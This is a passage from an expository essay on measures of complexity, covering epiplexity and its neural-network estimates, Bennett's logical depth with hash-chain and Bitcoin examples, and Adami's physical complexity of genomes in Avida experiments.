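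A few days after the paper appeared, the mathematician Brent Werness found that the version with swaps has the same problem. In a blog post also titled *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, Aaronson explained that a 2009 theorem by Thomas Liggett implies that the complexity of this version never becomes large either. The remaining rise was probably border noise that the correction had missed. This would fit the original finding that the highest score grew in proportion to the grid's width, since a border row has as many random cells as the grid is wide.

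Because of the error, this simulation no longer supports the idea that complexity rises and falls, though the error doesn't refute the idea either. Aaronson suggested trying a tendril of cream whose tip moves at random through the coffee, and thought that the Ising model near its critical temperature would almost certainly score high. *The information-theoretic complexity of differentiable functions* (2026) reconsiders the coffee cup with a continuous range of colours, but gives only a heuristic argument that complexity rises from almost zero and then returns to zero.

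### The definition of epiplexity

Sophistication stays low for mixing fluids, as noted earlier, but Aaronson and colleagues suggested that limiting the programs' computing time might solve this problem.

If a time limit is added to Koppel's measure in the obvious way, by comparing descriptions with the shortest program that runs within the limit, every string scores almost nothing. Koppel requires that a model always stop, which rules out a general-purpose interpreter but allows one with a built-in timeout. This one short interpreter can then serve as the model for every string.

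Marc Finzi, Shikai Qiu and colleagues, who prove this in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, therefore start from a source of data $X$ instead of a single string. They consider all programs $P$ that can do two things within a time limit $T$: generate random samples, and calculate the probability of any given outcome. The best program is the one with the shortest total description:

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P}\left\{|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}, \qquad S_T(X) = |P^*|$$

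Here $|P|$ is the program's length in bits, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data using the program. Epiplexity, $S_T$, is the length of the best program. *Time-bounded entropy*, $H_T$, is the average code length under that program, and it measures how random the data look to an observer with this much computing time.

The biased coin used earlier to illustrate two-part codes has very low epiplexity and high time-bounded entropy, because the best program only has to contain the coin's bias. A program that memorized one record of tosses would have a worse score, because code length is averaged over every record the coin might produce.

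### Pseudorandom numbers

A *pseudorandom generator* is a program that expands a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can reliably distinguish from coin tosses. "Fast" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the data.

Suppose a generator expands a seed of 256 bits into a million bits. The seed determines the output, so the output's Shannon entropy is at most 256 bits, and its Kolmogorov complexity is at most 256 bits plus the length of the generator. The output is highly ordered by both measures, although an observer without the seed would see only noise.

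Finzi and colleagues prove that for fast observers the time-bounded entropy is close to the full million bits, and that the epiplexity of an output of $n$ bits is at most

$$c + n\,\varepsilon$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is the greatest advantage that a fast program can have over guessing when it tries to tell the output from coin tosses. For a secure generator, $\varepsilon$ is so small that the second term hardly matters. The proof works because any fast program that compressed the output noticeably would also distinguish it from coin tosses. Like most of modern cryptography, the theorem assumes that secure generators exist.

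### A high score from a secret key

Finzi and colleagues also prove that epiplexity can grow without limit, but their lower bound grows only in proportion to $\log n$, which they acknowledge is a very modest amount of structure. For a million bits, $\log_2 n$ is about 20, which counts as practically zero in the theorems on effective complexity.

The source in the proof produces a random number $x$ and a scrambled version of it, $F_K(x)$, where $K$ is a fixed secret key. The scrambled part looks like coin tosses to a fast program without the key, but a program that contains the key can predict it exactly. If the key has $m$ bits, storing it adds $m$ bits to the program and saves more than $4m$ bits of code.

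This measure counts a repeated random block as random detail, as sophistication does. It can't count the key as random detail, because the program must be able to calculate the probability of any given output. Without a stored key, the program would have to check whether any possible key could have produced that output, and a fast program that could do this would break the scrambling.

The proof shows that for at least one key the best program is longer than about $\log_2 m$ bits, but it doesn't identify that key. The best program is at most about $m$ bits long, because a program that contains the key is about that length. The structure in this example may therefore be mostly the key, which can itself be as random as coin tosses.

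A fast observer also could not learn the key from the data. The definition limits how long the finished program runs, but not how long it takes to find that program. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) makes a related point, calling epiplexity a "static, in-principle quantity" that leaves out how learning is carried out and the resources it requires.

### Estimating the score from a learning curve

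Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks to predict the data. A network's *loss* is its average surprise, in bits, at each new piece of data, or token. The simpler of their two estimates adds up how far the loss at each step exceeds the final loss:

$$S_T(X) \approx \sum_i \left(L_i - L_{\text{final}}\right)$$

The estimate of structure is the area under the learning curve and above its final level. If the loss falls in a straight line from 5 bits per token to 3 over a million tokens, the estimate is a million bits. With pure noise the loss never falls, and with a simple pattern it falls almost at once, so both have a small area. Excess entropy is a similar area, under the curve that plots uncertainty about the next symbol against the length of the known past, and above the entropy rate.

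The second estimate trains one network on the predictions of another and adds up the differences between them. It is more rigorous because it gives an explicit code for the finished network, but it usually takes two to ten times as long. The first estimate is typically several times larger, although the two mostly rank data sets in the same order. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither provides a signal that takes little computation and could guide a network's training, so for now comparing data sets by epiplexity is easier than maximizing it directly.

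The area is large only if the loss keeps falling for a long time, so slow learning raises the estimate. Finzi and colleagues derive a formula for this effect from the regular way loss usually falls as networks and data sets grow. With an exponent of 0.28, which is typical for text, data that need twice as many tokens to reach each level of loss have about 21 percent higher epiplexity. A badly tuned network could also learn slowly and inflate the area. The researchers limit this error by searching for the network size, amount of training and learning rate that give the shortest total description.

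The estimate can also be too low. On the data with the secret key, an ordinary network would probably make no progress on the scrambled part, so the estimate would be close to zero however long the key was.

### Three automaton rules

In their first experiment, Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict what a random row of 64 cells becomes after 48 steps of an elementary cellular automaton. The starting row determines the answer, so an observer with unlimited time would find nothing random in any of the three rules they tested.

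Rule 15, which produces periodic behaviour, had low epiplexity and low time-bounded entropy because the networks quickly learned to predict it. Rule 30 is chaotic, and the networks made no progress in predicting it, so it had maximal time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. Rule 54 produces moving structures that interact when they collide. The networks kept getting better at predicting it, but slowly, and it had high epiplexity and moderate time-bounded entropy.

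Three eight-bit rule tables produced one simple source, one apparently random source and one with a lot of learnable structure. This ranking satisfies the boundary conditions without anyone having to choose how much to blur.

### Reversing and deleting data

The remaining experiments changed how much of the data a network received, or in what order. One used a large collection of chess games from the website Lichess. In one version, each record listed the moves and then the final position, and in the other, the position came first. Anyone who knows the rules can work out the position from the moves, but working out the moves from the position is much harder. With enough computing time, the version with the position first had higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity, although the records contained the same information.

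Another experiment used rule 30 with only 4 steps and 32 cells, few enough for a network to learn. The researchers hid some cells of the starting row. With $h$ cells hidden, the loss eventually fell to $h$ bits, the lowest possible value, but the computing time needed grew exponentially with $h$. The networks behaved as if they tried all $2^h$ possible contents of the hidden cells and eliminated those that didn't fit. Epiplexity rose as more cells were hidden, as long as the networks could still learn the task.

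The third experiment used Markov chains with eight symbols, in which the current symbol sets the probabilities for the next. Each example consisted of a table of these probabilities, with none, some or all of its columns removed, followed by a sequence of 512 symbols. When the table was complete, a network only had to look up each probability. When all the columns were removed, it had to estimate the probabilities from the earlier part of the sequence. When only some were removed, it had to do both, and epiplexity was higher than in the other two cases.

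The researchers raised the score by deleting part of the data in the last two experiments and by reordering the data in the chess experiment, without adding any content. Someone who wanted to maximize epiplexity could therefore take existing data and make them harder to model, stopping just before they became too hard to learn.

Finzi and colleagues could reply that the structure is real, because the networks did have to learn more. The program that makes the data only has to apply a rule and erase some cells, while a program that predicts the data has to infer what was erased. On this view, epiplexity correctly measures what an observer has to learn, even when cells have been deleted. But if the aim is to make the data themselves richer, the measure can be gamed by deleting data, because a table with missing columns is not richer than a complete one.

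Because of the same gap between making and predicting, data with a high score may be easy to produce. Finzi and colleagues think, but haven't proved, that there is probably no fixed limit on how far the epiplexity of a fast program's output can exceed the program's own length. If they are right, some high-scoring data can be produced quickly by a short program, even though predicting them requires a long one.

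### Whether the extra structure is useful

There is some evidence that networks can use what they learn from high-scoring data. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on the two versions of the chess records, then tested the networks on two new tasks. Both versions led to similar accuracy on chess puzzles, but networks trained with the board first were significantly better at judging which side had the advantage and by how much.

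Estimates for natural data also broadly match experience. English web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images, and the abilities of networks trained on text also transfer most widely. More than 99 percent of the information in the images was random. An existing method that selects training text by favouring sources whose loss is falling fastest raised both epiplexity and later performance, although its designers had aimed at neither.

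Finzi and colleagues say that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better performance on any particular task, because the measure counts structure "irrespective of its content". A network can learn a lot of structure that is irrelevant to the tasks people want it to do.

To deal with this, *Financial Epiplexity* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026) replaces the raw score, for investors, with the improvement in predicting a chosen target, such as future returns, minus the length of the model. This makes the measure more useful, but its value now comes from the choice of target. The paper also lists as a limitation that the choice of representation could be abused. Finzi and colleagues found that changing the representation, by encoding images as tokens in a different way, significantly raised the images' estimated epiplexity.

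### Whose computing time counts

More computing time usually increases the amount of structure an observer measures, but it can also reduce it. When Finzi and colleagues increased the computing time for rule 54, epiplexity rose at first, probably because networks that predicted the final row directly learned more of the moving structures and their collisions. Beyond a certain budget, networks that worked through the intermediate rows did better, and epiplexity dropped abruptly. These networks had probably just learned to apply the rule at every step, which takes a much shorter program.

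Kotha, in *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)*, gives the example of the theorems that a proof checker accepts. A short program with unlimited time can describe them by listing every possible text and checking each one. The best program that runs in limited time would probably have to store commonly used pieces of mathematics, which would make it longer. Finzi and colleagues accept that even natural data might have a short description for an observer who could simulate the laws of physics, but argue that no real observer could do the computation.

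An observer's knowledge can affect the score in the same way as its computing time. Noguer i Alonso notes that a learner can learn a great deal from simulated market crashes if it sees only the prices, but that the score can collapse if it also has the simulator's code. Noguer i Alonso calls this dependence on the observer a strength, which seems right for an investor who wants to know what a particular model can learn. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), which uses a related definition, also treats the quantity as dependent on the observer and reports estimates under stated assumptions about models and resources.

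Dependence on a computing budget is reasonable when comparing data sets, since everyone can agree on the budget beforehand and the measure gives low scores to both noise and pseudorandom output. It is a more serious problem when epiplexity is the quantity to maximize. People who agreed to maximize it but had different computers could disagree about which of two data sets was better, and a collection that scored high on one computer could score low on a faster one, even though the data was the same.

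## Logical depth and long computations with pointless outputs

Epiplexity limits computing time, whereas *logical depth* uses it as the score. Strings of high effective complexity have enormous logical depth. The physicist Charles Bennett, who introduced the measure, argued in 1988 that a message's value lies in the work that its sender has probably done and its receiver no longer has to do. His example was a table of the positions of the moon and planets over a hundred years. The table contains no more information than the laws of motion and the starting positions, but it saves its owner the calculation. *Logical depth for reversible Turing machines* (Vitányi, 2019) gives the similar example of a book on number theory. Its theorems all follow from a few definitions, so its Kolmogorov complexity is very low, but deriving them again would take a long time.

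### The fastest plausible program

A string's shortest program may be extremely slow. A program that contains the whole string and prints it is always fast, but it may be much longer. To decide which programs count, logical depth uses a *significance level* $b$, the number of bits by which a program may exceed the shortest one. The depth is the running time of the fastest program within this allowance:

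$$\operatorname{depth}_b(x) = \min\{\text{time}(p) : p \text{ prints } x \text{ and } |p| \le K(x) + b\}$$

As $b$ grows, more programs qualify, so the depth falls or stays the same. It reaches its lowest values when $b$ is large enough to allow the program that prints the string directly.

Bennett's own version replaces $K(x)$ with $K(p)$, so it compares each program with the shortest description of that program. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, Bennett (2012) explains this by treating a program as a possible explanation of its output. A program that is $s$ bits longer than necessary relies on $s$ bits of ad hoc assumptions. An object is deep if every fast explanation of it relies on such assumptions.

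In *Complexity in the Universe*, Bennett also states the idea as a statistical test. Among programs generated from random bits that print $x$, if fewer than one in $2^b$ finish within $t$ steps, then $x$ is $t$-deep with $b$ bits of confidence. With $b = 20$, the chance that such a program produced $x$ within $t$ steps is less than one in a million. In *On the rate of decrease in logical depth*, Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2017) gave a short proof that this version agrees with the one based on compressing programs, apart from a small change in $b$.

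### Constant strings, random strings and the digits of π

Logical depth meets both boundary conditions because constant and random strings are both shallow. A short loop can print a constant string quickly, and a program that contains the whole random string can print it quickly while staying within the length allowance. However, logical depth doesn't separate an object's regularities from its random details.

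The depth of π's digits is harder to judge. Bennett considers the second million digits, which a small program can print by computing π and discarding the first million. He says only that this string may be deep, because nobody has ruled out a program that is both short and fast. Vidal and Delahaye, in *Universal Ethics*, say that the first million digits have a large logical depth. That claim seems too strong. An ordinary computer can now calculate a million digits in about a second, so their depth is at most about a second of computing, provided the allowance covers the few thousand extra bits that a fast method may need.

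*Relativized depth* (2021) calls an infinite sequence deep if, under any computable time limit, the shortest program for its first $n$ symbols is longer than it would be without the limit, by an amount that grows without bound as $n$ increases. The list of which programs eventually stop is deep by this definition. Random sequences are shallow, and so is every sequence that a program can compute, including the digits of π.

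### The slow growth law

Bennett wanted a measure that could not rise suddenly. According to the *slow growth law*, a fast deterministic process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast process that uses chance can do so only with low probability. The proof for strings runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose $x$ is shallow. Then some fast program $p$ prints it, and no description of $p$ is more than $b$ bits shorter than $p$.
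2. Suppose a fast process with a program of $k$ bits turns $x$ into $y$. Running $p$ and then this process gives a fast program for $y$, with about $|p| + k$ bits.
3. If $y$ were deep with $B$ bits of significance, some description of this combined program would have to be at least $B$ bits shorter than the program, because the program is fast.
4. That description would also yield $p$, since one can recover the combined program and cut off the second part. It would therefore compress $p$ by about $B - k$ bits.
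5. By the first step, $B - k$ can't be much more than $b$. So $y$ can be deep only at significance levels up to about $b + k$.

The third step needs Bennett's version of the definition. If the process discards most of $x$, the shortest program for $y$ may be far shorter than $p$, and the simpler definition would exclude the combined program for being too long. Bennett's version still counts it because it is nearly incompressible.

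The same argument covers coin tosses, since one can write them into the program. Only an unusually compressible series of tosses could produce a deep result, and such series are improbable. *Bridging Computational Notions of Depth* (2024) gives a more direct proof for infinite sequences. Any computable way of assigning probabilities to a process's inputs also assigns probabilities to its outputs. So if every computable assignment gives the output too low a probability, every one must also give the input too low a probability.

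Bennett illustrates the law with a bottle of sterile nutrient solution. A single bacterium will soon fill it with descendants, but without that bacterium the bottle would be extraordinarily unlikely to fill with bacteria. The first bacterium already has nearly all the depth of the full bottle, because copying is quick. Depth can also lie in the relation between two objects. A record of where the bits of a deep string differ from those of a random string of the same length looks random, so it is shallow, as is the random string. But the record and the random string together quickly yield the deep string, so the pair is deep.

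### A million hash values: a derivation

The definition of logical depth allows an object to be deep but useless. For example, a program could repeatedly apply a *hash function*, a scrambling rule that turns any input into a fixed number of bits, here 256, with no known shortcut. The program starts with a zero, applies the function to each successive result for $10^{15}$ steps, and prints the current value after every billion steps.

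The output is a million values of 256 bits, or 256 million bits in all. The program needs only the hash function's definition, a loop and two numbers, which together take perhaps 10,000 bits. Each step uses the previous step's result, so at ten million steps a second the computation takes a little over three years.

A longer program can save time by containing some of the printed values. If it contains the value at the end of a stretch, it can skip that stretch and continue from there. Each value costs about 256 extra bits and saves a billion steps, so the depth falls in a straight line as the allowance grows:

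| Extra bits allowed | Stretches skipped | Steps remaining | Time at ten million steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $10^{15}$ | 3.2 years |
| 25.6 million | 100,000 | $9 \times 10^{14}$ | 2.9 years |
| 128 million | 500,000 | $5 \times 10^{14}$ | 1.6 years |
| 256 million | 1,000,000 | almost none | less than a second |

We can be extremely confident that the output is deep, because it is as unlikely to have arisen with half the work as a fair coin is to land tails 128 million times in a row.

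Printing only the final value would take the same three years, but the output would not be deep. The value has 256 bits, so a program can contain it, and that program is far shorter than the one that computes it. Nothing distinguishes the value from 256 coin tosses, and a deep output must be long enough to provide evidence of the computation behind it. The program for the whole chain is also shallow if it is about as short as it can be. Bennett calls such a program "ambitious" because it sets off a long computation but contains no evidence that anyone has carried it out.

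The million values have no use. They look like noise, and starting from one instead of zero would give a million other values that are just as deep. Printing a value every trillion steps would give an output of the same length that is a thousand times deeper.

All this assumes that the hash function has no shortcut, which nobody has proved. Bennett similarly assumes that strong pseudorandom functions exist when he argues that deep objects can be produced efficiently. The result also depends on the type of computer. A machine with a thousand processors could start from 999 stored values, which take up about 256,000 bits, and finish in a little over a day. Bennett notes that depth on a serial machine and depth on a parallel one can differ.

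Bennett also gives an example that needs no unproved assumption. A program simulates every computation shorter than $2^N$ steps, then prints the alphabetically first $N$-bit string that those computations would produce with probability below $2^{-N/2}$ if programmed at random. This string is therefore $2^N$-deep with about $N/2$ bits of confidence. It is no more useful than the hash values, since it is special only because quick programs rarely print it. Producing it would take so much time and memory that Bennett calls the computation "utterly nonphysical".

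Which strings are deepest therefore depends on whether length or work is limited. If only length is limited, the time needed to compute the deepest strings grows faster than any computable function of their length, so nobody could make one of substantial length. If work is limited, the slow growth law implies that the output of a short program can't be much deeper than the number of steps the program runs. A hash chain comes close to this limit if the hash function has no shortcut. Its output has a short description but, by the definition of depth, takes a lot of work to compute.

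### What the Bitcoin blockchain's depth consists of

Vidal and Delahaye propose logical depth as the basis of an ethics, and one of their examples is Bitcoin's *blockchain*, the public record of every payment in the currency. They say its great logical depth makes it almost impossible to falsify in practice, and that the blockchain links depth with intrinsic value.

The record consists of blocks of payments. Each block has a header that includes a hash of the previous header, a hash that summarizes the payments, and a number that people called miners can vary. A block is valid only if the hash of its own header is below a set target. Miners can't predict which number will work, so they must keep trying. In the mid-2020s roughly one attempt in $2^{78}$ succeeded, so a block took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ attempts.

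A program for the blockchain can leave 78 of the freely chosen bits in a block blank and try all $2^{78}$ ways of filling them. On average, about one will give a valid block. This makes the program about 78 bits shorter, but it has to repeat the mining. A program that contains those 78 bits skips the search and needs only a moment to check the block. The hashes of earlier blocks take up more space, but they add almost no depth, because a program can recompute each one immediately.

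This stores far more evidence of work per bit than the hash chain, where 256 bits record only a billion steps. But extra bits also reduce the depth faster. Supplying 10 of the 78 bits cuts the search for that block to about a thousandth. A chain of a million blocks at this level of difficulty would take about $3 \times 10^{29}$ attempts to reconstruct. An allowance of 10 million bits would cut this by a factor of about a thousand, and 78 million bits would remove almost all of it, although that is only about 10 megabytes in a record of several hundred gigabytes.

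The payments add little to this depth. Much of their data consists of public keys and digital signatures, which a short program could calculate quickly from the owners' secret keys and the random numbers used in signing. Finding those secrets from the public record would be extremely hard, which makes the data what Bennett calls "cryptic". It is not deep, because a short program could still produce it quickly.

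The depth that comes from mining therefore lies in a list of numbers found by trial and error. A chain of empty blocks with the same targets would have just as much of it. Vidal and Delahaye are right that this work protects the record, since a forger would have to redo it, but it does so only because Bitcoin's users have agreed to accept the valid chain with the most work behind it. The numbers have no other use, so the example shows that depth can be useful for security but doesn't show that it is valuable in itself.

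### One more bit of allowance

A string's depth depends on the significance level and can differ enormously from one level to the next. Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2013), in *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs*, describe strings whose depth at one significance level grows faster than any computable function of their length, but is computable when the level is raised by one bit.

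Antunes and colleagues explained this in 2017 with an averaging argument. For some strings of each length $n$, the shortest program runs for longer than any computable function of $n$ would allow. Otherwise an algorithm could find the Kolmogorov complexity of any string by running all programs up to that limit and picking the shortest one that printed the string, which is impossible. With an allowance of roughly $n$ bits, however, the program that simply prints the string qualifies, and it is fast. The depth therefore falls from an incomputably large number to a small one as the allowance increases, one bit at a time, from zero to about $n$ bits. For a string of 1,000 bits, at least one of these steps must remove about a thousandth of the total or more, which is still an incomputably large amount.

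The published proof mistakenly assumed that a string's shortest program was the only incompressible program that printed it. Vitányi pointed out in 2019 that longer programs may also be incompressible and that some may be much faster, so the depth at zero allowance may be small under Bennett's version of the definition. He repaired the result using reversible computers, which keep their program along with the output. The simpler definition, which compares programs with the shortest one for the string, doesn't have this problem.

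These jumps don't occur in anything people can make by running a short program, because the output's depth can't exceed the work that produced it. The hash chain's depth falls by only a millionth for every 256 bits of allowance. But the choice of allowance can still reverse a ranking. Suppose a second hash chain runs ten times as long as the first but prints only 100 values, or 25,600 bits. With no allowance, the second chain is ten times as deep as the first. With an allowance of 20,000 bits, a program can contain all 100 values, so the second chain has almost no depth, while the first loses less than a ten-thousandth of its depth.

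Bennett considers it an advantage that the definition does not specify how to trade off the amount of work against the strength of the evidence for it. That is reasonable for a scientist who wants to report both, but someone who wants to maximize depth has to choose a trade-off, or at least a fixed allowance, and the definition gives no reason to prefer one to another.

### Estimates from unpacking times

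No algorithm can compute logical depth for every string. Bennett explains that with enough effort one can prove that an object is deep, but not that it is shallow, because some short program that is still running might eventually print it. Vidal and Delahaye reply that people already use approximations of Kolmogorov complexity, which has the same difficulty, and they hope for similar tools for depth.

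The most direct way to approximate logical depth is to compress a file and time how long it takes to unpack. The compressed file stands in for the shortest program, and the unpacking time for the running time. Hector Zenil Chavez, Jean-Paul Delahaye and Cédric Gaucherel ranked images this way, and microprocessors, faces, cities and fractals came near the top. Plain and random-looking images came near the bottom, although the random-looking ones had the largest compressed files.

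Unpacking times reflect very little of what depth is supposed to measure, even though this ranking matches most people's intuitions. A standard image format describes a picture with repeated pieces, simple predictions from neighbouring pixels and short codes for common values. Unpacking it takes time roughly in proportion to the picture's size, however the picture was produced. If someone stored the million hash values as an image, the compressor would find no patterns and keep the data almost unchanged. The file would unpack in a fraction of a second, so the product of three years of work would score about the same as coin tosses.

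The opposite error is just as easy to produce. If all shades in a noise image are equally common, a compressor can leave the pixels as they are, and the unpacking program only has to copy them. If the noise is mostly dark, the compressor can give the dark shades shorter codes, but the program then has to decode the pixels one by one. So dark noise would probably take longer to unpack than ordinary noise or a plain image, even though it has no more structure.

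Changing the compressor could raise the score even more. Some of the strongest compression programs take about as long to unpack a file as to pack it, which can be thousands of times longer than gzip takes. A file written in a deliberately slow format would take longer still. These delays don't affect the exact definition, which uses the fastest program within the allowance, but the estimate can be gamed because it uses the running time of whichever program someone chose.

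*Feasible Depth* replaces the definition of logical depth with two new ones, one based on machines with a fixed, finite memory and the other on programs that run in polynomial time. Under both definitions, trivial and random sequences are shallow and a slow growth law holds. These definitions are more rigorous than timing a program, but they apply to infinite sequences, so they don't provide a way to rank images.

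### Depth as evidence of history

Bennett could accept the hash chain without changing the theory. Logical depth is meant to show that an object has a long causal history, and the million values do show this. Bennett makes the same point with a ring-pull from a beer can, found on the ground outside a conference hotel. The ring-pull was "a trivial and worthless byproduct of biological evolution", but so implausible without that evolution that it probably made the ground nearly as deep as the civilization that had produced the beer. When someone at the conference asked how the ring-pull compared with the Alhambra, Bennett answered that the palace was deeper, "but maybe not much".

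By this measure, a fossil is deep because it could plausibly have arisen only through a long evolution. An old rock may be shallow, even though its isotopes show its age, because a computer could simulate its uneventful history quickly. Depth can also explain why complexity rises and then falls, which the coffee cup simulation failed to demonstrate. Bennett describes a simple cellular automaton whose state becomes deeper as its history lengthens. After an extremely long time, the state becomes shallow again because too little evidence of that history remains. Similarly, a bottle of bacteria is still deep just after the bacteria die, but not once they have decayed into simple substances such as carbon dioxide and water.

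The defence works for depth as a measure of history, but Bennett also connected depth with value. In a 2013 talk, *Computation and Civilization*, he asked whether the theory of computation could provide a "non-anthropocentric criterion of ethical or cultural value". The original idea about messages suggests why depth alone may not be enough to make something valuable. A table of planetary positions is valuable to a navigator, who would otherwise have to calculate them. The hash values also spare their receiver a long calculation, but nobody had any reason to do it.

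Another of Bennett's concepts, "wisdom", comes closer to usefulness. An object is wise if it is deep and makes a large and interesting family of other deep objects easy to compute. A table of which programs stop is wise because it would help answer many mathematical questions. The hash chain is not wise, because it helps with little except computing more of the same chain. But wisdom doesn't depend on computing time alone, because someone has to decide which families of objects are interesting.

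## Physical complexity: information about the environment stored in genomes

Bennett asked what increases when a system organizes itself, and proposed logical depth. In *Physical Complexity of Symbolic Sequences*, Adami and Cerf instead proposed *physical complexity*, the amount of information a genome holds about the environment in which it evolved. This measure depends on how much of the sequence an organism needs to survive and reproduce, regardless of how long the sequence took to arise.

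### Fixed sites and free sites

At some sites in a genome, almost any mutation kills or handicaps the organism, so selection keeps the same letter there. At other sites any letter will do, and mutations gradually randomize them. Comparing many genomes adapted to the same environment shows which sites are which. For a genome of $\ell$ sites in environment $e$, the physical complexity is

$$C = \ell - H(S \mid e)$$

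where $H(S \mid e)$ is the Shannon entropy of the sequences in the adapted population. The logarithms use the size of the alphabet as their base, so a DNA site where all four letters are equally common has an entropy of 1, equal to 2 bits. Estimating the entropy of whole sequences would take about as many organisms as there are possible sequences, which is a million for ten DNA sites and $10^{60}$ for a hundred. Researchers therefore usually add up the entropies of the individual sites.

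Suppose a population has genomes of ten sites:

| Sites | Letters in the population | Entropy per site | Information per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | The same letter in every organism | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | A in half the organisms, G in the other half | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 to 10 | All four letters equally common | 1 | 0 |

The total entropy is 3.5, so the physical complexity is 6.5 letters, or 13 bits.

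In random DNA, all four letters are equally common at every site, so the entropy equals the sequence length and the physical complexity is zero. Physical complexity can't be measured from a single sequence, because letters that hold information look just like letters that don't. Sophistication and logical depth are properties of a single string, but physical complexity depends on the population, so the same string can score zero in one population and its full length in another.

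Adami and Cerf wanted both random and regular strings to score zero, but the formula guarantees this only for random ones. If an environment kills every organism whose genome isn't all A's, selection fixes every site, and a genome of a hundred A's gets the maximum score of 100. Adami and Cerf argue that regularity means little without an environment, since a uniform string could stand for all of *Hamlet* if the coding rules were complicated enough.

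Adding up sites one by one also misses the connections between them. Transfer RNA, which cells use to translate genes into proteins, keeps its shape because certain letters pair up. In 33 sequences from the bacterium *E. coli*, Adami found that the letter at position 28 varied almost freely, with an entropy of 1.77 bits out of 2, but always determined the letter at position 42. The two sites seem to hold about 0.5 bits of information when measured separately, but together they hold 2.2. Adami and Cerf therefore counted each pair's entropy only once when they studied 32 sequences from another bacterium. They estimated a complexity of 44 letters out of 73, excluding the three letters that read the genetic code.

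### Growth in populations of computer programs

Much of the evidence about how physical complexity changes comes from Avida, because nobody can sample every stage of a natural lineage. Avida is software in which the organisms are short computer programs that copy themselves. Copying errors cause mutations, and the programs compete for processing time. Programs that perform certain calculations get more processing time and reproduce faster.

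Adami, Ofria and Collier (2000), in *Evolution of Biological Complexity*, kept 3,600 of these organisms on a grid. Each genome had 100 instructions, drawn from 28 types, and each instruction had a 1 percent chance of being miscopied. The ancestor could copy itself, but most of its code was nonsense. As the population adapted, more sites became fixed.

They examined one beneficial change closely, comparing the dominant genomes before and after it, 203 generations apart. To allow for connections between sites, they tested programs with up to eight mutations at once. From the results, they estimated the fraction $w$ of all possible genomes that would do at least as well, which gives

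$$C = -\log_{28} w$$

The complexity rose from 49.4 to 55.0 instructions, which means the share of genomes at least as good as the dominant one fell from roughly one in $10^{71}$ to one in $10^{80}$. Counting only mutants that did equally well, and excluding those that did better, reduced the increase to 3.0 instructions.

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida to study how a complicated ability arises. The environment rewarded organisms for performing nine logical operations on pairs of 32-bit strings. The hardest, EQU, outputs a 1 wherever the two strings agree and a 0 wherever they differ. Performing EQU multiplied an organism's energy supply by 32, while the simplest operations doubled it.

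EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In another 50 populations, only EQU earned a reward, and it never evolved, although these populations tried more genomes on average. No particular simpler operation was essential. When the researchers withheld the reward for one or two of the simpler operations, EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations.

In the most closely studied population, the first organism to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed the ability. Yet it differed from its parent by a single mutation. Of the 35 instructions, 22 also served simpler operations. The parent carried a mutation that had more than halved its fitness, but the offspring could not perform EQU without that mutation.

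Huang (2005), in *Analyzing Biological Complexity with Digital Organisms*, measured where the information for EQU came from in 24 similar populations. On average, the ability used 26.8 instructions' worth of information. About 72 percent of this also served other abilities that the organism still had, 22 percent came from abilities it lost when EQU appeared, and only 6 percent was new. In three populations, total complexity fell when EQU appeared because the lost abilities had held more information. Physical complexity can therefore grow slowly even when abilities appear suddenly, but selection needs useful intermediate steps.

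### Whether selection must raise the score

Adami and colleagues claim that in a fixed environment, physical complexity can only increase. They compare selection to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts fast molecules from slow ones and so creates order:

1. A population settles down until every site is as variable as selection allows.
2. A mutation that damages information lowers the fitness of its bearer, so selection removes it.
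3. A mutation that raises fitness spreads, and the sites it depends on become fixed.
4. With genome length constant, the population's entropy can therefore fall or stay the same, but it can't rise.

The argument applies to large, asexual populations in a single niche, where an organism's fitness depends only on its own genome. In a small population, harmful mutations can spread through the whole population by chance, and sexual reproduction can also let them accumulate. A change in the environment can make old information useless. A simple environment produces only simple genomes, because it contains little information for them to store.

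Even under these conditions, the third step isn't certain. A mutation could let an organism do the same job with fewer instructions, which would free some sites. Huang saw occasional falls in complexity and attributed some of them to more compact code.

The claim is more secure if complexity means the rarity of genomes at least as fit as the current one. Any genome at least as fit as a new, fitter type is also at least as fit as the old one, so the set of such genomes can only shrink as fitness rises. But the claim is then true almost by definition and amounts to little more than the statement that fitness rises.

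Mirmomeni, Punch and Adami (2014), in *Is information a selectable trait?*, tested the claim on 400 Avida organisms over 14,000 generations. They used the Price equation, which splits the average change in a trait $z$ into two parts:

$$\bar{w}\,\Delta\bar{z} = \operatorname{cov}(w, z) + E(w\,\Delta z)$$

Here $w$ is fitness. The covariance measures whether fitter organisms have more of the trait, and the other term measures how mutations change the trait between parent and offspring. With information as the trait, the covariance was positive on average and the mutation term negative, so selection was building up information that mutations tended to destroy. The two terms were much closer for genome length, and there was no gap between them for a neutral marker. Estimated information rose from about 15 instructions out of 100. It later declined at times, which the researchers attribute to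 their approximation and the high mutation rate.

In *Overcoming Problems in the Measurement of Biological Complexity*, Cebrian, Alfonseca and Ortega (2010) simulated sexual reproduction and found no steady increase in complexity. The genomes' entropy mostly fluctuated chaotically. They suggest this was because their model had no natural selection, so the simulation isn't a fair test of the claim.

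### A genome that copies a random key

The score can't exceed the number of sites, and it reaches that limit when selection fixes every site. Real sequences score well below it. Adami estimated that a 57-site section of a protein that controls body plans holds about 25 units of information in both rodents and primates.

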